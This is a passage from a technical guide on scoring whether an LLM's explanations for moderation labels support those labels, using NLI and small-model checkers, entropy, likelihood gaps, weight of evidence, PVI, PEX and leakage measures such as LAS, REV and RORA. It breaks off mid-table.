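where n_b is the size of a group, acc(b) the share of its predictions that were right and conf(b) its average confidence.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all of the encoder's scores by one number, T, before the softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The team chooses the T that minimises cross-entropy on explanations held out from both training and final scoring. Temperature scaling makes the margins better reflect how often the checker is right, but it never changes the ranking of the labels, so it can't correct a checker that prefers the wrong one.

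The meaning of a calibrated score depends on the labels used to calibrate it. If a team calibrates the checker on the LLM's labels, a score of 0.9 means that the LLM gives this label to nine in ten posts with similar explanations. The LLM may be wrong about many of those posts.

### An entailment model

A team without training data can use a model that already knows how to compare two statements. Models for natural language inference (NLI), the task in *e-SNLI*, estimate whether a premise entails or contradicts a hypothesis. For the shop post, the procedure is:

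1. Use the explanation as the premise: "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns."
2. Write one hypothesis per label: "This text is a threat", "This text is an insult" and "This text is neither a threat nor an insult".
3. Run the model once for each hypothesis and record the probability of entailment.
4. Divide each probability by their sum to get a distribution over the labels.

The fourth step can mislead because it would turn entailment probabilities of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 into 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The first label would then seem to have decent support, although the explanation entails none of the labels. Keeping the original probabilities as well is safer.

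In the hypothesis, "this text" could refer to the explanation, which describes a threat but does not make one, so "The post is a threat" is probably better. "Neither" is awkward in any wording, because an explanation would have to rule out both a threat and an insult to entail it. The model can apply the team's definitions only if the hypothesis includes them.

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) used entailment (NLI) models to select training data. They fine-tuned small language models, of 200 million to 2.7 billion parameters, to answer questions and explain the answers, using 48 examples per run. The models then answered and explained new questions. An "approximator" scored each pair of explanation and answer by averaging the outputs of three ready-made entailment models, based on RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART. Pairs that scored above a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the task,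 joined the training data for a second round. The second round improved accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model size, but the smallest model got slightly worse on commonsense questions. The largest model's accuracy on offensive posts rose from 71.7% to 76.1%.

The approximator also worked as a check on answers. On all four tasks, the pairs it selected had more accurate answers than randomly chosen pairs, and the pairs it scored lowest had the least accurate answers.

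How far this supports explanation-only scoring depends on the premise, which Chen and colleagues chose by hand for each task. For the task of finding the nonsensical sentence of two, the premise was just the explanation, such as "you can't drive a computer". The hypothesis was the chosen sentence, "i drove my computer to the gas station", and a high probability of contradiction counted in the answer's favour. For offensive posts, the premise was the post itself, and the hypothesis combined the label with the explanation. This tests whether the post bears out the explanation, which is closer to grounding than to support. The result on offensive posts, the closest of the four tasks to moderation, is therefore not evidence for a checker that never sees the post.

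*Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (Yoo, Zhang and Cao, 2025) describes a comparison that needs less compute. It turns the explanation and a definition of the predicted class into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the texts have similar content. The paper calls this score "class entailment alignment", though it doesn't use an entailment model. An explanation about antenna structure would get a low score for the digital communication class. But the score covers only the classes that the LLM predicted, so it can't show that another class would have fitted better. To measure support, a team would have to compute it for every label.

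### A small generative model

The checker can also be a small LLM that reads the explanation and chooses a label. The prompt contains the explanation, the labels and their definitions, and ends with words such as "The answer is". Instead of letting the model write freely, a program calculates how likely the model is to continue with each label. If label k consists of tokens t₁ to tₘ, its score is

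sₖ = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | prompt, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

and a softmax over these scores gives the probabilities. Each extra token usually lowers the sum, so long label names start at a disadvantage. Single letters avoid this, although the model may then favour a letter or a position in the list, and the team should vary the order. The main attraction of this design is that the definitions are in the prompt. When the moderation policy changes, the team can edit the prompt without retraining anything.

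Zahedzadeh and Bahrak used this scoring method in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* to find out how short an explanation can be. Seven LLMs answered 2,590 multiple-choice science questions in English and in Persian translation, and explained their answers. The LLMs then rewrote each explanation under nine length limits, the tightest of which allowed a tenth of the original words. A program masked option letters and any option text copied into the explanations. Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then read the question, the options and the masked explanation, and gave each option a probability.

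Without any explanation, Qwen chose the correct English option 71.17% of the time. Full-length explanations raised this to between 85.00% and 90.74%, depending on which LLM wrote them. In Persian, accuracy rose from 47.85% to between 69.23% and 82.60%. Under the tightest limit, Qwen still scored above 84% in English with explanations from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, but below 75% with those from Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1, which was not much better than with no explanation.

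Short explanations can evidently carry most of the useful information, which is encouraging for anyone who asks for one or two sentences. But Qwen could see the questions and would have answered most of the English ones correctly without an explanation. A checker that saw only the explanation would start from the roughly 25% accuracy of guessing among four options, and nobody knows how well it would do with a tenth of an explanation. The gains were also measured against the correct answer, which was not necessarily the one the LLM had chosen.

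Zahedzadeh and Bahrak also report the average probability of the correct option, but accuracy is the safer comparison because the probability baselines are harder to trust. In Persian without explanations, Qwen reportedly gave the correct option an average probability of 72.82%, although it chose that option less than half the time. Both figures can be true only if Qwen gave the correct option nearly 100% whenever it chose it and nearly 50% whenever it chose another.

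Cosine similarity, which Yoo and colleagues use as a score, can miss a loss of support for the answer. Some shortened explanations had cosines of at least 0.85 with the originals but supported the correct answer noticeably less. This can happen when two texts cover the same subject but only one contains the step that leads to the answer.

### A large model as the judge

A large model can judge explanations without extra training, and Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way in *SMARTER*. They trained two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, to label hateful posts and explain the labels. GPT-4o-mini received each predicted label and its explanation, without the post, and had to classify the explanation as entailing the label, contradicting it or being neutral, or report that one of the two was missing. It chose "entail" for 96.4% to 99.6% of explanations,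 depending on the dataset and the model. One of the researchers independently judged 150 random cases, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance). At these rates, though, 150 random cases would include only three or four explanations that did not entail their labels, so the kappa is weak evidence of how well the judge detects failures.

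The smaller models were much worse at choosing labels than these rates might suggest. Their macro-F1 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge must have accepted explanations for many wrong labels. The models may argue competently for whatever label they choose. The judge may also have been lenient. It never answered "neutral" when it compared explanations with labels, although its instructions reserved that answer for vague or unrelated explanations. Some explanations also made the task trivial by giving away the label. A published example ends by calling the post "an example of implicit hate", which was the predicted label.

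The few contradictions followed patterns. Llama tended to describe something negative or offensive in a post and then label it "normal", whereas T5 tended to open with a label and reject it at the end. When the labels were six finer categories of implicit hate, both models' explanations sometimes relied on the definition of a different category. A checker should detect Llama's contradictions easily, but T5's are harder because an encoder might rely on the label at the start and miss the rejection.

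Yoo and colleagues also used an LLM judge that received only the explanation and the label, and returned a confidence score. They say the judge would give a low score to a patent on data encryption whose explanation describes data compression. But the judge cannot see the patent, so it could detect this error only if the label was about encryption. If the LLM had also chosen a label for compression, the explanation would match the label.

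The most important difference between these judges and a checker is their task, rather than their size. A judge is given the label and has to decide whether the explanation is compatible with it, and "the tone and content fit this category" is compatible with any label. A checker isn't shown the LLM's label and has to pick one itself, so the same sentence doesn't help it choose. A team can also give a large model this blind task by removing the label from the prompt and listing all the options. That would be a sensible way to test a small checker on a sample, but routine use would require another LLM call for every post. Nghiem and colleagues suggest deploying a lightweight NLI checker that would alert moderators when inconsistencies pass a threshold.

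## Entropy, likelihood gaps and the weight of an explanation

A team with a million items to sort has to turn the checker's probabilities for each explanation into a single score, and the usual scores can rank the same explanations very differently. The three explanations that the LLM might attach to the label "insult" for the shop post are enough to show this. Suppose a checker trained on equal numbers of explanations for each label gives these probabilities:

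| Explanation | Threat | Insult | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns." | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| B: "The tone and content fit this category." | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| C: "It is an insult because it is insulting." | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

### How uncertain the checker is

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the checker spreads its probability over the labels:

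H(e) = −Σ_y q(y | e) · log₂ q(y | e)

Logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits. It is 0 if one label has all the probability, and log₂ K if all K labels are equally likely, which is 1.58 bits for three labels. For explanation A, the three terms are 0.137, 0.269 and 0.152, which add up to 0.56 bits. The entropy is 1.58 bits for B, almost the maximum, and 0.22 bits for C.

An entropy of 0.56 bits means little without a starting point. On a site where 90% of posts are "neither" and the rest are half threats and half insults, the label frequencies alone have an entropy of 0.57 bits. A checker that learned nothing from an explanation would look just as certain there as it does about A. The entropy gap allows for this by measuring how far the entropy falls once the checker has the explanation:

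ΔH(e) = H(∅) − H(e)

Here H(∅) is the entropy without any explanation. An encoder trained only on explanations may give arbitrary output for an empty text, so calculating H(∅) from the label frequencies in its training data is safer. In the example those frequencies are equal, so H(∅) is 1.58 bits. The entropy gap is then 1.03 bits for A, less than 0.01 for B and 1.36 for C.

The entropy gap can still miss a strong explanation. Suppose the checker starts from the 90% site's frequencies, reads an explanation, and then gives 90% to "threat" and 5% to each of the others. The explanation has changed which label is most likely, but the entropy is the same, so the gap is zero.

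### How much the checker favours another label

Neither of these scores depends on the label the LLM chose. Explanation A has an entropy of 0.56 bits whether the LLM answered "insult" or "threat". The likelihood gap does depend on it, because it compares the LLM's label ŷ with the best alternative:

G(e, ŷ) = log₂ q(ŷ | e) − max_{y ≠ ŷ} log₂ q(y | e)

The gap is positive exactly when the checker assigns the LLM's label a higher probability than any other label. Each extra bit doubles the ratio of that probability to the probability of the most likely alternative.

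| Score in bits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.56 | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Entropy gap | 1.03 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| Likelihood gap for "insult" | −3.7 | −0.08 | +5.6 |

A moderator who sorted these items by entropy would look at B first and probably never reach A, which clearly describes a threat. Sorting by likelihood gap puts A first by a wide margin, because the checker rates "threat" about 13 times as likely as "insult". C gets the best score in every row because it leaks its label. No score based only on these probabilities could detect the leak, because an excellent explanation might produce the same probabilities.

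Entropy can also mislead when the checker agrees with the LLM. Probabilities of 0.48 for "insult", 0.47 for "threat" and 0.05 for "neither" have an entropy of 1.24 bits, which is lower than the 1.37 bits for probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. But the first explanation barely supports "insult" over "threat", while the second makes "insult" three times as likely as either alternative. The likelihood gap is therefore the better main score. When the gap is near zero, entropy is useful for distinguishing an explanation that fits two labels, perhaps because their definitions overlap, from one that fits them all.

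### Usable information

Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another to a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with this assumption using encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains a lot of information about an opponent's plans in Shannon's sense, because enough computation would decrypt it, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

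Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of models, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT could produce. For explanations E and labels Y, the definitions are:

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

H_V(Y | E) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[e](y)

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | E)

The term f[e](y) is the probability that model f gives to the label y when given e. The first line is the lowest average loss any model in the family can reach without explanations, and the second is the lowest with them. The difference, I_V, is the usable information, which is the number of bits by which explanations reduce this family's uncertainty about the label.

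The same explanation can be informative for one checker and useless for another. Suppose the LLM writes, "The post meets rule 4(b) but not 4(a)". A generative checker with the policy in its prompt can determine the label from that sentence, but an encoder trained on few examples with rule numbers can extract almost no information from it. The encoder's low score would reflect a gap in its training, and the explanation might still be good.

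*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing a text can't add to the Shannon information it contains about its label, but can make that information easier to use. An LLM's explanation is a processed version of the text, which may be why DeBERTa classified research papers much better from ChatGPT's explanations than from the original text when labelled papers were scarce.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single items, calling the result pointwise V-information (PVI). Applied to explanations, their recipe is:

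1. Fine-tune a model g′ to predict labels from explanations.
2. Fine-tune a second copy g on the same labels with empty texts, so that it learns only the label frequencies.
3. For an item that neither copy has seen, calculate PVI(e → y) = log₂ g′[e](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

For the label "insult", the PVI is −2.25 bits for A, +0.03 for B and +1.54 for C. The negative value for A means the label frequencies alone would have predicted the LLM's label better than the explanation did. If a checker is perfectly calibrated to the labels, PVI and the entropy gap have the same average over many items. They can differ greatly on a single item, as they do for A, because only PVI depends on the item's label.

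Ethayarajh and colleagues tested PVI on ordinary texts with human labels. On three datasets, the texts that BERT classified correctly had an average PVI 2.5 to 3.0 bits higher than those it got wrong. Some of the items with the lowest values were mislabelled, so PVI may help find labelling errors. However, the ranking depended on the model. PVI values from different models had a correlation above 0.80 on SNLI, the dataset underlying e-SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a harder dataset about whether sentences are grammatical. If explanations are similarly hard to classify, two reasonable checkers could send quite different items to the moderators.

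The experiments also show why accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training a checker. After ten passes through the SNLI training data, usable information had fallen to its lowest point for all four models, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models assigned lower probabilities to correct labels well before they started choosing wrong ones. The average loss on held-out explanations would reveal this decline earlier.

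In theory, usable information is never negative, because a model can always ignore the explanation. Estimates of it can be negative, however, and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* reports −0.222 for film-review sentiment. Across the paper's seven datasets, usable information had a correlation of 0.895 with average rationale length, but this is weak evidence for asking for longer explanations. Five of the seven values are within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the film reviews and a set of school mathematics problems. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure that counts only the information an explanation adds to a restatement of the input and label.

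### Weight of evidence

The likelihood gap doesn't account for how common each label is. On the site where 90% of posts are "neither", a checker that got no information from the explanation "The tone and content fit this category" would use the label frequencies and give "neither" a probability of 0.90. If the LLM had also chosen "neither", the likelihood gap would be log₂(0.90 / 0.05), or +4.2 bits, so the explanation would seem to support the label strongly even though it gives no reason for it.

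The weight of evidence removes this effect. Let h and h′ be two labels. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h after reading the explanation as P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e), and likewise for h′. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(e), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

log [P(h | e) / P(h′ | e)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds, and the first term on the right is the prior log-odds. The last term is the weight of evidence, which measures how much more likely the LLM is to write this explanation for a post with label h than for one with label h′. A checker doesn't estimate that directly, but it provides what is needed to calculate it as a difference:

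W(h/h′ : e) = log₂ [q(h | e) / q(h′ | e)] − log₂ [q₀(h) / q₀(h′)]

where q₀ stands for the label frequencies in the checker's training data. For the vague explanation on the 90% site, both terms are 4.2 bits, so the weight is zero. The correction also helps rare labels. Suppose an explanation on that site makes "insult" ten times as likely relative to "neither" as it was before. The odds rise from 1:18 to 10:18, so the likelihood gap is still negative, at −0.8 bits, but the weight of evidence is +3.3 bits. In the original example, the labels were equally common, so the weight for "insult" against its best alternative equals the likelihood gap.

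Alan Turing used this measure to break codes in the early 1940s, as Good (1979) recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. Turing's unit was the deciban, about a third of a bit, which Good considered roughly the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good explains why the difference between two probabilities is a poor measure of evidence. A rise from 0.50 to 0.75 is as large as a rise from 0.75 to 1, but the first triples the odds, while the second amounts to proof.

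Weights of evidence also add up, so a moderator can find the sentence responsible for a mismatch. Suppose the first sentence of an explanation has a weight of −3 bits for "insult" against "threat", and the first two sentences together have a weight of +1 bit. Given the first sentence, the second contributes +4 bits. The moderator could then check whether the post supports that sentence.

With more than two labels, the result depends on which alternatives the LLM's label is compared with. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) allows a comparison with either one alternative or all the others combined. Combining them can hide a mismatch between the label and the explanation. If the LLM chose "insult", the three labels start out equally likely, and the checker gives 0.50 to "threat", 0.45 to "insult" and 0.05 to "neither", the weight for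 "insult" against everything else is +0.7 bits, even though the explanation favours "threat". It is safer to compare the LLM's label with each alternative separately and keep the lowest weight.

Whether to correct for label frequencies depends on what the team wants to know. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a fever that doubles the odds of flu. The weight of that evidence is the same whether flu is common or rare, but a patient with a fever is unlikely to have flu if hardly anyone has it. The weight of evidence is therefore the right score for judging an explanation, while the uncorrected probabilities of a checker trained on human labels are a better guide to whether the label is correct.

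Even informative explanations will sometimes count against a correct label. Turing worked out how much weights vary if they follow a normal distribution. Good gives the example of an average weight of 16 decibans (5.3 bits) in favour of the truth, which corresponds to odds of 40 to 1. One weight in six would then fall below 4 decibans, and by the same formula about one in eleven would be negative. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, but it would be suspicious if a checker never gave a correct label a negative weight, as the explanations might be leaking their labels.

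These scores may need to be put into plain words before moderators use them. "The explanation makes a threat 13 times as likely as an insult" is easier to follow than "−3.7 bits". When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues taught ten machine-learning practitioners to read weights of evidence, seven struggled with prior probabilities, and some confused negative weights with negative input values.

### PEX

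The PEX score of Zhao and Daumé is a weight of evidence, but it doesn't involve a second model. It measures how an LLM's own explanation changes that LLM's confidence in its answer, with the original text still in the prompt:

PEX(e) = log [p(a | x, e) / p(b | x, e)] − log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)]

Here p is the LLM's probability, x the question including the text, a the LLM's answer and b the opposite answer. The score could also compare how likely the LLM is to write the explanation after each answer. Zhao and Daumé avoided this because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate reliably and depends on its length.

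They tested the score on two tasks, classifying hotel reviews and Amazon product reviews as genuine or fake. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5, in versions with 7 to 13 billion parameters, did little better than chance. Fine-tuning on reviews with known answers raised their F1 scores to 94% and 93% on the two tasks. Each model then explained its answers, usually with two or three reasons. An explanation failed if its score was negative, as it was for 61.7% of Yi's explanations, 75.4% of Llama-2's and 85.6% of Mistral's.

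Mistral's explanations scored −5.6 on average for hotel reviews. If the logarithms are natural, a typical explanation reduced the odds of the model's own answer by a factor of about 270. That seems too large a drop to result from weak arguments alone. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, because it used only questions and answers. The models could easily have become extremely confident in that format and less confident when an "analysis" appeared in the prompt. If this lowered a model's confidence in its answer from 99.9% to 99%, the score would be −2.3, although the model would still be almost certain of the same answer.

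Mistral's other results fit this suspicion. Zhao and Daumé sampled many explanations for each review, and even the best one for each hotel review scored −2.1 on average. A fairer baseline would be the model's confidence with a neutral explanation in the same place. The failure rates show only that most explanations came with a drop in confidence, not that they argued for the other answer.

The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé compared scores from three prompt formats and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, which they describe as relatively robust. But a tau of 0.4 means that two formats rank 30% of pairs of explanations in opposite orders. That is acceptable for comparing models on average, but high for deciding which individual items a person should review.

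They then trained the models to write explanations with higher scores. For each review, a model wrote 80 explanations, and the researchers took examples from the top and bottom of the ranking, using the highest and lowest 10% for hotels and 5% for Amazon. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, did the rest. Average scores rose in all six cases:

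| Model | Hotel reviews, before and after | Amazon reviews, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | −6.5 → −3.7 |
| Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | −1.7 → 0.1 |

The paper summarises these as improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading on a scale that passes through zero. Yi's rise of 3.8 points on hotel reviews counts as 292% because Yi started close to zero, while Llama-2's larger rise of 6.6 points counts as only 169%. Half of the averages were still negative after training.

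Some of the gain may have come from label leakage. In both of the paper's main before-and-after examples, the explanation written after training opens by stating the answer ("The review is truthful for the following reasons"), while the earlier one doesn't. Stating the answer could raise the score regardless of the reasons that follow.

A separate test suggests that the training also made the explanations more useful. Zhao and Daumé trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 of the original model's answers and explanations, then measured how well it predicted that model's answers to new reviews. The student received no explanations during the test, so they could not leak the answers. Its F1 score was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with explanations from the preference-trained models than with explanations from models that were only fine-tuned. The largest gain, an average of two results for Yi on Amazon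 reviews, is also one of the least certain. With 10 examples, the score rose from 68.0 to 81.9, but the margins of error were 11.8 and 8.1 points. With 20 examples, it rose from 82.9 to 88.4.

PEX requires the LLM's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. A team could use the same formula with a checker's probabilities and the label frequencies, but the score would measure something different, because the checker isn't given the post and didn't produce the label. The PEX results don't show how often such a checker would find a mismatch.

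### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these scores treat the checker's probabilities as accurate, and overconfidence affects them differently. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an encoder for detecting AI-written text that needed a temperature of about 2.15, meaning its log-odds were more than twice as large as they should have been. The encoder was trained to rank texts correctly, not to produce accurate probabilities, so a checker trained with cross-entropy would probably need less correction.

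Suppose the checker for the shop post needs the same temperature. The likelihood gap for A shrinks from −3.7 to −1.7 bits but stays negative, because temperature scaling never changes which label is more likely. The entropy of A rises from 0.56 to 1.25 bits, much closer to B's, and a cut-off at 1 bit would now flag A.

The correction can change the sign of the weight of evidence, because it shrinks the posterior log-odds but not the prior log-odds. On the site where the prior favors "neither" over "threat" by 4.2 bits, an uncorrected posterior of 6 bits gives "neither" a weight of +1.8 bits. After correction, the posterior is 2.8 bits and the weight is −1.4 bits. The checker therefore has to be calibrated before the weight of evidence is used, but not before the sign of the likelihood gap is used, since the correction doesn't change that sign.

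Encoders differ widely in how much correction they need. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of DeBERTa's large version ranged from 0.013 on a dataset where it was 98% accurate to 0.141 on one where it was 71% accurate. Its probabilities were least reliable on the hardest of these tasks, where a team would find them most useful.

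The scores can be untrustworthy even when the ECE is low, because ECE tests only the probability of the checker's preferred label. The likelihood gap for A also depends on the 0.07 that the checker gives to "insult". If the right figure were 0.03, the ECE would hardly change, but the gap would grow by more than one bit. Very small probabilities have the largest effect. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so every program has to set a minimum probability. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* uses one in a million, which allows log-odds of up to 20 bits. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) replaces zeros with 0.005, which would limit them to about 7.6 bits. With a minimum of one in a million, a few extreme items can dominate an average, so the median is a better summary.

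The checker may also misread unfamiliar writing. If a team switches to an LLM that writes "conditional intimidation of the addressee" where the old one wrote "warns of harm", the checker may spread its probability evenly, which makes a good explanation look vague, or confidently choose the wrong label, which makes it look like a mismatch. The emotion-classification study suggests that the average effect can be small. Its encoders had an ECE of 0.046 to 0.058 on familiar kinds of text and 0.057 to 0.065 on unfamiliar ones. But people wrote those texts, and a new LLM may change the style of every explanation at once.

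A temperature fitted to the old explanations may not fix this. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that such corrections have important limitations when new data differ severely from the old. It also found that calibration error doesn't always rise with unfamiliar data. In some newer models it fell even as accuracy dropped, so calibration alone would not reveal the extra mistakes. After any change of LLM or prompt, a team should therefore retest the checker's accuracy and calibration on hand-labelled explanations before comparing new scores with old ones.

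## Explanations that give the label away

Even a perfectly calibrated checker would assign "insult" a probability near 0.97 after reading explanation C, "It is an insult because it is insulting". That probability is right, since anyone who saw only that sentence would guess the same label. The item therefore passes, even though the explanation gives no reason for the label.

Leakage does less damage when the checker can also read the post, because the words "see what happens" would count against "insult". An explanation-only checker has only the explanation to go on. Leakage can even hide a mismatch. Suppose the LLM writes, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns, which makes this an insult." This is explanation A with a last clause added. The checker would flag explanation A, but the added clause may well lead it to choose "insult", because a label's own name is the easiest clue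 for an encoder to learn.

### Naming, paraphrasing and giving a decisive reason

An explanation leaks its label if it names the label and gives no other evidence for it. "This post is an insult" leaks because it gives no reason. "The writer calls the reader a thief, so this is an insult" also names the label, but the reason would still point to "insult" without the last five words.

The explanation "The post is demeaning and meant to offend" paraphrases the label without naming it. It would fit every post that the team labels an insult, so it gives no information about this one and should count as leakage too. The boundary is blurry, because "warns of harm" is also close to a definition of a threat. One workable test is whether a moderator could check the explanation against the post without deciding the label again. A moderator can look for a warning about returning to the shop, but judging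 whether a post is "meant to offend" is much the same task as labelling it.

The explanation "The writer says they will burn down the reader's house tonight" reveals the label as surely as the word "threat" does, but only because it gives a decisive reason for that label. This shouldn't count as leakage, because the check is meant to find such explanations. A team that penalised them would end up preferring vague ones.

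Researchers define leakage differently. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the term for restating or paraphrasing a label. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count any explanation as leaking if a model can predict the label from the explanation alone. Their method marks both "You can not infer they are at church", which paraphrases the label "neutral", and "A girl is not a boy", which is a good reason why a sentence about a girl contradicts one about a boy.

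### Separating leaking explanations from the rest

Hase and colleagues wanted to measure how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers. The observer was a T5 model. They trained it on inputs and explanations together, sometimes withholding one or the other so that it learned to use both. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score works like this:

1. The observer predicts the model's answer from the input alone, then from the input and the explanation. The explanation's benefit is 1 if only the second prediction is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise.
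2. The observer predicts the answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation goes into the leaking group, and if it fails, into the non-leaking group.
3. The researchers average the benefit within each group, then take the plain average of the two results:

LAS = ½ · (mean benefit of leaking explanations + mean benefit of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the label, and these raise the observer's accuracy in their group from 80% to 99%. The other 100 lower accuracy in their group from 70% to 65%. The average benefit over all 1,000 explanations is 16.6 points, but LAS is (19 − 5) / 2, or 7 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

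Human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 points on a commonsense quiz and 4.3 on e-SNLI. The researchers also trained T5 models to answer and explain in four ways. The best design, which wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3 and 6.7. The worst scored −15.8 on e-SNLI, although the observer predicted 93.7% of that model's answers correctly with the explanations. The score was low because the non-leaking explanations, which counted for half of it, misled the observer. Two more runs with different random seeds scored −5.6 and −4.7, so LAS can be unstable when one group is small.

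Three of the researchers then took over the observer's role for 600 items. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked. T5 failed to predict the answer from 214 of the explanations, but the researchers could predict it from 87 of those. The sample was deliberately weighted towards unusual cases, so this share may not hold elsewhere. Still, a small checker will fail some explanations that are clear to a person.

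### Is it a warning or a pass?

The second step of LAS is almost identical to explanation-only scoring, but LAS treats recovering the label from the explanation alone as a sign of leakage, whereas the support check treats it as a pass. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label, and the *e-SNLI* classifier recovered the label from almost exactly the same share of explanations.

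The warning is appropriate when researchers want to know how much an explanation adds for an observer who already has the input. An observer who predicts the label more accurately with the explanation may have understood the model's reasons or may just have copied the answer. If the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, copying is possible, so it makes sense to analyse those items separately.

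Recovering the label is the right criterion for a support check, provided that the smaller model infers it from the reasons and not from the label's name. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking explanations bad in themselves and remark that good explanations tend to leak. In their study, crowd workers' ratings of explanations were more clearly associated with whether T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone than with whether it could do so from the explanation and the input together.

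For a moderation team, leakage makes passes less trustworthy than failures. When an LLM's explanation gives away a label, it is nearly always the label the LLM chose, which pushes the checker towards agreement. Leakage is therefore unlikely to be the cause when the checker picks a different label, but when the checker agrees, the team has to find out whether it would still have agreed if the explanation hadn't named the label.

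### Counting only what the explanation adds

Chen and colleagues objected that LAS can't distinguish a reason from an empty restatement. To show this, they merged each question with its answer into one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". These "vacuous rationales" add nothing to the question and the answer, but they received high LAS scores on commonsense questions.

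REV uses such a restatement, b, as its baseline. The researchers fine-tuned one T5 model, g, to predict the label y from the explanation and the restatement, and another, g′, to predict it from the restatement alone. The score is the difference between their log-probabilities:

REV = log g[e, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

This score is the pointwise usable information of the explanation, except that it compares the explanation with a restatement instead of an empty text. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it makes the label less likely.

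In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced explanations with sentences from a knowledge base that contained the correct answer but had little to do with the question. These sentences scored 0.26 on average over 250 questions, compared with 1.14 for human explanations. Individual scores were less reliable. For a question about forms of government, "Monarchies are countries" received an appropriately low score of −0.94. But for a question about where to put a car near a house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human explanation's 0.48.

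Jiang and colleagues point out that REV works only if the restatement leaves some doubt about the label. For the shop post, the restatement would be something like "'Come near my shop again and see what happens' is an insult". From that sentence, g′ would predict "insult" with near certainty. The label's log-probability would be close to zero, the highest possible value, so even an excellent explanation could add almost nothing.

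This may already have happened on e-SNLI, where human explanations scored only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.79 on one of the commonsense datasets. Chen and colleagues blame formulaic explanations such as "A implies B", but these restatements also gave away the label. For example, "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" clearly expresses entailment. Any team with a few fixed labels would face the same problem.

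### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues also object that LAS has no value at all if every explanation leaks, since the non-leaking group is then empty. Their own method, RORA, tries to remove the influence of the leaking words:

1. Train a very simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and measure how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaks. The researchers chose a simple model because it should pick up shortcuts but not reasoning.
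2. Blank out those words and have a T5 model fill the gaps once for each possible label. The correct label stays the same in every version.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if its predictions are not optimal for each version separately.
4. Subtract the log-probability that a model without the explanation gives to the correct label from the log-probability that the evaluator gives to it.

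Suppose the explanation is "The writer calls the reader a thief, so this is an insult", and the correct label is "insult". The second step might produce versions that end "so this is a threat" and "so this is neither". An evaluator that relies on the ending would get both versions wrong, so training favours one that relies on the accusation of theft and is right every time. The penalty, called invariant risk minimisation, strengthens this effect by discouraging the evaluator from using clues whose meaning changes between versions.

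The main test used yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The researchers scored the relevant facts, the facts followed by "The answer is True", a restatement of the question and answer, and the answer alone. The table also includes a version of RORA that skips steps 1 to 3 and trains its evaluator on the original explanations.

| Score | Facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer alone |
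|---|---|---|---|---|
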